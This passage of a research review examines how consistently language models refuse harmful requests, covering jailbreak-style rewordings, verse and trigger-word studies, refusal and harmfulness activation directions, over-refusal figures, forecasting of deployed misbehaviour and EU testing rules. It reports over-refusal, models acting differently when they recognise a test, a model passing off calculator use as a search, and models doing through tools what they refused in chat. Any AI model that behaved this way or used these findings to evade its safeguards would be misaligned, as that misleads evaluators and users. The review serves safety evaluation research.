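The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the desired response, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the harmful examples. The formula does not represent the reason for a refusal. If many harmful examples begin with "Can you help me" and few harmless ones do, the model can lower its loss by treating that phrase as a sign of harm.

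To test for this, Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of each harmful training request and kept the harmless remainder. They used a small Llama model that rarely refused anything before fine-tuning, when it refused 3.6% of these remainders. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, it refused all the remainders. When harmless examples were given 80% of the weight in fine-tuning, it still refused 71%, but this fell to 45% when the remainders were loosely reworded and so had less in common with the training requests. The model had evidently learned to refuse requests partly because they resembled the harmful ones in its training. The effect may be weaker in large developers' models, which are probably trained on more varied harmful examples than the small set used here.

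### Gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual style or language well enough to answer it, without having been trained to refuse requests written that way. They called this mismatched generalisation. They also pointed out that training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse, which may partly explain why restyled prompts that add a task have a large effect.

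Differences between languages fit this account. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages, for which safety examples are presumably scarcer.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger won't solve the problem and could make it worse if abilities grow faster than safety training. The poetry results only partly support this. Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models gave unsafe answers to verse prompts less often than larger models from the same developer. This was true of GPT-5 nano, which gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the 1,200 verse prompts, compared with 6.1% for GPT-5. But Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers more often than the larger Qwen3-Max (69% against 55%), and GPT-OSS-20B gave them more often than GPT-OSS-120B.

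The idea is also hard for outsiders to test, because developers rarely publish their safety data. When a style gets past a model's refusals, one can always say that the training missed that style.

### Detecting harm without refusing

Some researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from text, to see whether it detects harm in the requests it answers. They subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "direction" associated with harmfulness. They can find a direction for refusal in a similar way, then add either direction to the activations and see how the output changes.

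Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. In one test, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The directions clearly had different effects, but the test is imperfect because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the refusal direction mainly makes refusal words more likely, and "No" is such a word.

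Kompella and Mahajan found that in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, the harmfulness direction was nearly the same across languages. Its cosine similarity between English and the others was about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. But its similarity to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was close to 0. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones.

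They conclude that the gap in refusals between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm. That seems too strong, since harmful and harmless requests were about one and a half times as far apart in English as in the other languages. The model detected harm in all six languages, but a weaker signal may partly explain why it refused less often in some of them.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that one type of deliberate attack on Llama 3.1 8B weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, another did the reverse, and a third weakened both. So a model sometimes fails to detect harm in the request and sometimes detects it but answers anyway. With two of the three attacks, the harmfulness signal was strong while the model was writing its answer, apparently too late to stop it. Ordinary paraphrases may work differently.

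### Explicit language in benchmarks

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that models refuse benchmark prompts largely because of blatant language that real attackers would avoid. They rewrote prompts from three benchmarks to remove this language but keep the harmful purpose, and tested ten models on each set.

| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, rewritten |
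|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

These increases are far larger than those from ordinary paraphrase. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 81% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts and 89% of the HarmBench ones, compared with 12.4% under at least one of Zhou and colleagues' five wordings. Ordinary paraphrase presumably changes so little because it keeps most of the explicit terms.

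The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The rewrites changed both the vocabulary and the setting of the requests, so the results can't be attributed to trigger words alone. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and judged the answers, and the tested models ran with reasoning off or low where possible. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they have a commercial interest in better datasets.

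Zhang and colleagues measured how single words affect refusals in eight small open models. Adding one unrelated harmful word to the end of a request that the models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmful prompts that the models had refused, replacing the most alarming word with a milder synonym cut refusals by 8 to 23 points. Yet the measured harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the additional answers were harmless. Single words therefore seem to affect the refusal rate much more than the rate of unsafe answers.

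Reacting to such words isn't always a mistake. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no synonym that kept the meaning without the association with harm, because the alarming word was the name of the harm.

### Why does verse work?

Bisconti and colleagues did not isolate the feature of verse that weakens refusals. It could be the imagery, the metre, the unusual words or the narrative framing.

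In their follow-up, Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed such features in 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, again using Qwen3-14B. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems from unsafe to safe, and adding it turned 7 of the 30 prose prompts from refused to unsafe. The researchers attribute those seven changes to the replacement of explicit words to make the prompts rhyme. On average, changing one feature altered about 16% of the safety labels, not much more than the 12% of requests whose labels changed when Larsen repeated identical prompts to a smaller Qwen model at temperature zero.

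Swapping the explicit vocabulary between the poems and the prose was the only change that consistently affected the outcome. This supports the trigger-language explanation, but the result comes from one model, and the paper gives no count for this comparison.

A better experiment would use four versions of each request, in prose and in verse, each with explicit and with neutral vocabulary. If the main problem is too little verse in safety training, models should often answer the explicit verse but refuse the neutral prose. If trigger words matter most, models should refuse the explicit verse and often answer the neutral prose. Recording the harmfulness signal in the same runs would show whether the model had missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

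The results might well support more than one explanation. Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' own safety training relies on the same blatant language as the public benchmarks. If so, trigger words would matter because safety training is too narrow.

### Can training close the gap?

One approach is to train a model to reason about a request before answering. Golchin and Wetter describe this as the main direction of recent work, but note that attackers can also exploit the reasoning.

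A simpler experiment tested whether including reasons in the training examples helps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned small models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The refusals in the safety examples contained a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", an explanation of the problem, or both. The table shows how often two of the models over-refused, counting partial refusals, and how often they complied with harmful requests in adversarial tests.

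| Refusals in training | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Mistral 7B | Harmful compliance, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful compliance, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase and explanation | 60% | 48% | 21% | 16% |
| Phrase only | 54% | 45% | 25% | 27% |
| Explanation only | 35% | 24% | 20% | 15% |

Dropping the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal and left resistance to adversarial prompts about the same. Dropping the explanation weakened that resistance, especially in Mistral. However, without the stock phrase, compliance with one set of plainly harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. These models learned to give reasons in their answers rather than to reason before answering, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning models.

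Another approach is to judge the answer instead of the request, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does. In principle this should depend less on wording, since dangerous instructions are equally dangerous however the user asked for them. But the model that judges answers can learn shortcuts too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that in one dataset for training judges, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmless", which encourages a judge to treat refusal phrases as proof of safety.

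Chua and colleagues trained models on both the request and the answer, with the aim of linking the harmfulness signal to refusal. For a harmful request, their method adds the penalty

max(0, *m* − *p*₁) + max(0, *m* − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure the strength of the harmfulness and refusal signals and *m* is a target. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. A matching penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm missed in the request can still lead to a refusal.

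Across four types of attack, the average unsafe-answer rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both models over-refused less than the original versions. This is the most encouraging result of the group, but a model that resists known attacks may still refuse inconsistently when ordinary requests are reworded.

Developers can also train on more wordings. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines consistency training as encouraging a model to behave the same way when only the framing, style or context of a prompt changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared two versions of this training. Matching the model's answers across wordings protected better against attacks, while matching its activations left how often it refused harmless requests almost unchanged.

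It is less clear whether such training carries over to unfamiliar styles. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests with rewritten versions for training, and another 100 in the same format for testing. This tests whether the training works on new requests, but not on new kinds of rewording. The difference matters because a model's results can vary across styles, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did.

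Training on more harmful requests can also make over-refusal worse unless the harmless examples are well chosen. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 they made by removing the harm from the harmful training requests. They counted refusals by phrase matching, so their refusal rates are approximate.

| Llama 3 model | Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | Maths questions refused | Harmless but dangerous-looking requests refused |
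|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 85.7% | 0% | 16.8% |
| With general harmless examples | 1.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| With 248 matched examples | 8.0% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

With the general examples, the model refused nearly everything, including school maths. The matched examples worked much better although there were few of them, probably because they differed from the harmful requests only in being harmless. But the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, over three times as many as before the training.

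## Do test results before release predict refusals in real use?

Developers and buyers want a test to predict which of several models will be safest and how often a given model will produce unsafe answers in real use. Refusal tests rank models fairly well, although most of the evidence for this compares them with other tests and not with real use. The little public evidence on how well these tests predict the rate of unsafe answers suggests that they do it poorly. That evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which got much better forecasts by replaying real conversations than by using its usual set of difficult prompts.

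### Ranking models

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested whether models that do well on established safety tests also do well on new prompts. They had a language model write harmful requests based on a public database of AI incidents, and kept 1,768 prompts, including reworded variants. They then compared 24 models' results on these prompts with their results on aiXamine, a leaderboard that combines nine existing safety tests.

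Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings.

| Established tests | τ, all new prompts | τ, prompts written from incidents | τ, reworded variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven refusal tests | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.735 |
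| Best single refusal test | 0.658 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Worst single refusal test | 0.185 | −0.060 | −0.064 |
| Average of two tests for harmful language | −0.121 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

A τ of 0.670 means about five in six pairs of models ranked in the same order on the old and new prompts. The average of the seven refusal tests did slightly better than the best single test and far better than the worst. A buyer who relies on one test could therefore get a nearly worthless ranking.

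The leaderboard's overall safety score had almost no correlation with the new results (τ = −0.016), because it also includes two tests that scan answers for harmful language. The Qwen 3.5 models gave safe responses to 97% to 99% of the new prompts but scored only about 42% on one of those two tests. Including an over-refusal test can also make an overall score a worse predictor. On ten models from another leaderboard, HELM Safety, the over-refusal test XSTest correlated negatively with the new results (τ = −0.511), since models score higher on it by answering harmless requests.

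*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that benchmarks agree more closely on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content than on privacy, political campaigning, or hate, harassment and violence.

None of this evidence compares a test with real use. The new prompts in SSP-Bench are also a test, and the researchers chose them to be difficult and to separate strong models from weak ones. Ordinary requests probably differ more from the established tests than these prompts do, so the established tests' rankings may well agree less with rankings from real use than with those from SSP-Bench.

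### A good ranking with the wrong rates

Kendall's τ measures only how closely two rankings agree. If three models give unsafe answers to 1%, 2% and 3% of test prompts but to 5%, 30% and 60% of later requests, τ is still a perfect 1.

In SSP-Bench, GPT-4o's safety score fell from 97.3% on the leaderboard to 68.0% on the new prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Claude 3.5's stayed at 99.3%. The lower scores don't predict refusals in real use either, because the researchers deliberately picked hard prompts.

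Changing the judge can also shift the rates without changing the models' ranking much. When Deniz and colleagues scored 20 models with a second judge, the average share of safe answers rose from 75% to 96%, but the ranking stayed nearly the same (τ = 0.865).

These rates are also uncertain because they differ between two sets of results that use the same main judge. GPT-4o's safe share is 68.0% in the main results but 42.0% in the comparison of judges, and Gemma 3 27B's is 85.5% in the main results but 13.5% in the comparison. Gemma's lower figure would put it last, so the discrepancy casts some doubt on the rankings too.

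### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the behaviour of a model it hasn't yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
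3. Have another model grade the answers for each type of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
4. After release, grade real answers in the same way and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Some of these, such as producing disallowed sexual content, are cases where the model should have refused, but others, such as deceiving the user about tools, have little to do with refusals. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real results, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

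The replays predicted whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall more often than "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in launch decisions and in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%, barely better than chance. These percentages fit 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so the sample was probably small.

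The forecast rates were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

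Overall, the replays predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently, but a developer can't know beforehand whether it will.

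Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't run the model exactly as ChatGPT does. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Real rates also drifted while a model was in use, and for the median type of misbehaviour, they varied more during that time than they changed between successive models. Even an accurate forecast can therefore go out of date before a new model is released. Updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain part of the drift.

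OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes both scores on difficult prompts and estimated rates on a sample that resembles real traffic. The score for hate was 0.868 out of 1, compared with 0.943 in the neighbouring column. OpenAI found that this result was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### What outsiders can check

Real conversations are private, so outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates from ChatGPT.

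The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. The researchers also ranked the models on each type of misbehaviour, by forecast and by real rate. The average Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.57. This is one of the few public figures on how well a test ranks models in actual use, and it suggests that such tests are a useful but rough guide. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six types of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for the rest.

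The public evidence has large gaps. OpenAI's main study leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products. No other major developer seems to have published a comparable study.

Its rates also count bad answers as a share of all graded answers. Checking a refusal rate directly would require knowing the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in real use. Providers may be able to calculate this from their monitoring after release, but they don't have to publish it.

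### Failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would still happen about 100 times in a billion messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to such failures. For each request, they measured the probability of a harmful output, which can be above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. They then studied how the highest probability, *p*, grows with the number of requests, *n*. For the riskiest requests, it roughly follows

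−ln *p* = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *c* and *k* come from a fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 2%.

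In the main experiment, the researchers sent requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is a crude proxy for a harmful answer.

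The method also assumes that requests in real use will be of the same kind as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. A forecast based on a benchmark's original wordings therefore wouldn't cover users who phrase the requests differently.

Another approach estimates the risk of a harmful answer to a single request with fewer samples. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary tries will produce none about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for the difference between the two versions. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. To forecast failures in real use from these estimates, a developer would still need to know how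 often users send each kind of request.

### What changes between a test and real use

The share of requests that are harmful has a large effect on the rate of unsafe answers in real use. A refusal benchmark contains only harmful requests, but most real traffic is harmless. If a share *h* of requests is harmful and the model answers a share *u* of those unsafely, unsafe answers to harmful requests make up *h* × *u* of all answers. With *u* at 5%, a product in which 1 request in 1,000 is harmful will give 5 unsafe answers to harmful requests per 100,000 requests. If 1 request in 50 is harmful, the same model will give 100.

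*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) tries to account for this by weighting test results by factors including the number of users and how common and severe each problem is. In scenarios about suicide attempts by US adolescents, it estimates a potential burden of harm about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. This figure depends on both how many people use each product and how well each model responds. It also relies on rough proxies and on an automatic judge that agreed exactly with experts on 77% of 30 answers.

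Real requests also arrive mid-conversation, while most refusal tests send a single message. OpenAI's replays include the earlier messages but produce only one new answer, so they can't show what happens when a user asks again after a refusal. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were of average rates in ordinary traffic, so the result may not hold for users who keep asking.

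A model may refuse an unsafe request in chat but carry it out when it has a tool for it, such as one that sends messages or changes files. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in chat with what they do through tools. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

### The same prompts through different services

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, shows that refusal rates can vary widely between deployed models. The researchers sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models, five times each, with the same system prompt. The requests come in sets of three that describe the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or protein from an officially listed dangerous agent. The strict refusal rate, which counts deflections as refusals, ranged from 0.1% to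 94.6% across the models.

| Model | Harmless target | Borderline target | Dangerous target | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

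Overall refusal rates are a poor way to rank these models. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate, but it refuses nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh but separates harmless from dangerous targets better than any other model in the test.

Part of the variation probably comes from the services the researchers used to reach the models. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other answers) were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 78 when the analysis allows for similar results within each model. The judges attributed 99.8% of the 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models to safety policy. In a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, every refusal from Anthropic's models came back as a content-filter notice.

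Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than to the models alone. If they are right, a refusal rate measured through one service may not apply to the same model behind different filters. However, they didn't test any model through two services, so their results can't show how much of the difference the filters cause.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy, though not their refusals, through the API and in the corresponding chatbot. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Changing the system prompt and other available settings did not reliably close the gap.

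*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a much larger difference between ChatGPT and the API in responses to users with delusional ideas. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. For GPT-5, the differences were much smaller, and the API version behaved better overall. Developers therefore can't predict how a chatbot will behave by applying a standard correction to API results.

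In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave almost identical results, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about harmless targets. Test results for one version therefore don't reliably predict results for the next.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might refuse more often during the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. Replaying conversations therefore largely avoids the problem.

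Those conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, not refusals. Refusal benchmarks may be just as easy to recognise, since many use unusually blunt language. But a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so while answering. In the tests of deceptive behaviour and cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

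*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined whether reasoning about being tested affects how often the open model Qwen 3 32B refuses. The researchers took cases in which the model had reasoned this way and had it continue with or without that passage. In one group of cases, the model refused 44.9% of the time with the passage and 32.9% without it, counting only continuations that did not mention being tested again.

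According to the paper, these two sets of continuations are not strictly comparable, because excluding those that returned to the subject may have removed different kinds of cases from each set. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning caused the extra refusals. If the reasoning did cause them, tests that the model recognises as tests would overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

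## Do the EU's testing rules assume that refusals are consistent?

Under the EU's rules, a single refusal rate doesn't count as proof that a model is safe, and parts of the Code of Practice are hard to satisfy by testing only one wording of each request. But neither the AI Act nor the Code explicitly requires providers to reword their test prompts, so a provider could assume that refusals are consistent without checking.

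The claim that the rules assume consistency comes from the verse study. Bisconti and colleagues write that both the static benchmarks used for compliance with laws such as the AI Act and the Code's expectations for reducing risk "assume stability under modest input variation". They conclude that benchmarks alone may systematically overstate how robust a model is and want regulators to add stress tests that vary the style and narrative framing of prompts.

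Anyone who uses a benchmark with one wording per request to predict how a model will handle other wordings assumes that refusals are consistent. Whether the law also assumes this depends on what evidence it accepts, and Bisconti and colleagues cite no article of the Act or measure of the Code on this point.

### Where the rules rely on fixed tests

Article 55 of the Act calls for standardised protocols, and Annex XI lets providers report results from publicly available evaluation protocols and tools, or from other methods. Many public safety tests are fixed lists of prompts, so a provider that reports its score on a well-known benchmark seems to be doing what these provisions describe.

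That is the Act's best support for the claim, but it is fairly weak. A standardised protocol could specify ten wordings per request as easily as one. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which would make little sense if lawmakers had expected models to respond the same way to every phrasing.

The Code of Practice relies on fixed tests in two places. The first is the lighter testing that providers do between full assessments. These tests don't have to meet the quality standards in Appendix 3, so a quick automated test with one wording per request is acceptable. The results help the provider decide whether to look more closely, but they would not show that a model's refusals had become less consistent if its average score had not changed.

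Second, Appendix 2 lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment. The provider must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
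- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences and minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

Independent evaluators don't have to test a qualifying model for that risk before release, so a few benchmark scores can help determine whether anyone outside the company tests it. But the provider must use state-of-the-art benchmarks and leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors.

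The word "known" in the third condition matters most for consistency. A new model might refuse as many dangerous requests as the reference model in their original wordings, but far fewer when users rephrase them. A provider that tested only the original wordings wouldn't know this and might think the condition was met. The Code doesn't state that refusals are consistent, but under this condition a provider can proceed as if they were.

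### What a full evaluation requires

Evaluations for a full risk assessment must meet the stricter standards of Appendix 3, including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines all three terms.

Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. Results from a fixed list of prompts can be reproducible without showing how a model responds to other wordings. In the paraphrase experiment, GPT-4o-mini's safe answers stayed safe when the same prompt was run again, but not always when it was reworded.

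Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. The glossary lists optional ways to show this, including large samples, checks on labelling, and re-running a test under different conditions while varying parts of it, such as "the strength of prompts". That phrase is the closest the Code comes to mentioning prompt variation, but the Code doesn't define it, and it could refer to how hard a prompt pushes the model, whatever its exact wording.

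External validity, or how well the results represent behaviour outside the test, is harder to show when the test uses only one wording of each request. If users phrase the same request in many ways, a refusal rate based on one phrasing is a poor guide to how often the model refuses in real use, unless the provider can show that phrasing makes little difference. But a provider may demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting how the test differs from real use, so some providers might argue that a note admitting they used only one wording is enough.

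The strongest argument that the Code requires evaluators to reword prompts comes from Appendix 3.2. It covers elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do or tends to do, and lists prompt engineering as one technique. Providers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. Even the least capable misuser can rephrase a refused request, so an evaluator who stopped at the first refusal would fall short of that standard. But an evaluator only needs to find one wording that works, and doesn't have to report how often the model's response changes between wordings.

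Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test how well their safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure, and to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them and whether they are likely to weaken. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so conditions other than attacks may also matter. A safeguard that fails when an ordinary user phrases a request differently is not working as planned.

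The more a provider relies on the safeguard, the more thorough this testing must be. One provider might argue that its model knows too little to help anyone build a weapon, so refusals hardly matter. Another might concede that its model has the knowledge but argue that the model reliably refuses to share it. The second provider would find it hard to justify testing only one wording of each request.

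The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for users getting around safeguards, which suggests that it doesn't assume refusals are consistent. The margin must also account for uncertainty in the assessment itself, for example the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A provider whose earlier refusal tests proved too optimistic should therefore leave a wider margin. But a provider that has never measured how rewording affects refusals has little basis for deciding how wide the margin should be.

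Finally, Appendix 1 lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Code doesn't define the phrase, but *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inconsistent or unpredictable behaviour across similar inputs. If that reading is right, the Code treats inconsistency as a possible danger that providers should consider.

On balance, these provisions imply that a provider should test reworded requests if its case for release depends on refusals. This argument will probably get stronger, because the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. As researchers routinely test several wordings, a test with only one becomes harder to describe as state of the art. A material improvement in evaluation methods can also be a reason to update a Model Report.

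### Safeguard or nuisance?

Under the Code, providers test refusals as a safeguard, but remove them when measuring what a model can do because they interfere with the measurement.

Suppose a reference model answers 60 out of 100 difficult biology questions correctly. A new model could answer 75 but refuses 20 of those, so it scores 55. It looks less capable than the reference model although it could answer more of the questions, and a user might get some of the refused answers by rephrasing the questions.

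The benchmark condition in Appendix 2.2 mainly concerns this second role. It requires the new model's scores to be equal or lower, except for minor increases in capability, so the benchmarks are evidently meant to measure capability. On a refusal test, a higher score would normally be safer. The appendix is therefore weak evidence that the Code treats refusal benchmarks as reliable. The risk is that refusals lower a dangerous model's capability score and help it qualify as similarly safe.

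The Code partly guards against this. Providers must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3, so the elicitation rules apparently apply. Evaluation teams must have engineers to fix such refusals, computing budgets that allow for re-runs and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for an evaluation, which should be enough to try more than one wording.

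Another solution is to count refusals as successes. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this when it tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. In the biology example, this would raise the new model's score from 55 to 75. The method may overstate what a model can do, since it might have failed some of those tasks, but in a safety assessment that is more cautious than understating it.

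A provider that tests only one wording per request may overestimate how well refusals protect against misuse and underestimate what the model could do without them. Both errors make the model look safer than it is. The Model Report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place and with its capabilities fully elicited, so the AI Office should be able to see the two assessments separately.

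### What public benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues, from the same group as the verse study, tested whether the public benchmarks that developers report could supply the evidence the Code requires. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of them widely used by large developers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each question tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with experts' labels (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

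They then grouped the labels under the Code's four compulsory risks. The Code doesn't say which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so this grouping is their own. The last column below counts only labels for the capabilities most closely tied to each risk.

| Risk | Labels | As a share of all questions | Labels for closely related capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
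| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. It includes 104,640 labels for false or invented information and 56,249 for discriminatory bias. Many of the labels for false or invented information come from ordinary exam questions that a model could simply get wrong. Only 642 labels concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Some questions also have several labels, so adding up the labels can count a question more than once.

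None of the six benchmarks is a refusal test. Prandi and colleagues selected them partly because developers use them in public reports, and acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well providers test refusals. Over 36,000 questions were labelled as concerning unreliable performance, but none of the benchmarks systematically checked whether small changes to the input alter the answer.

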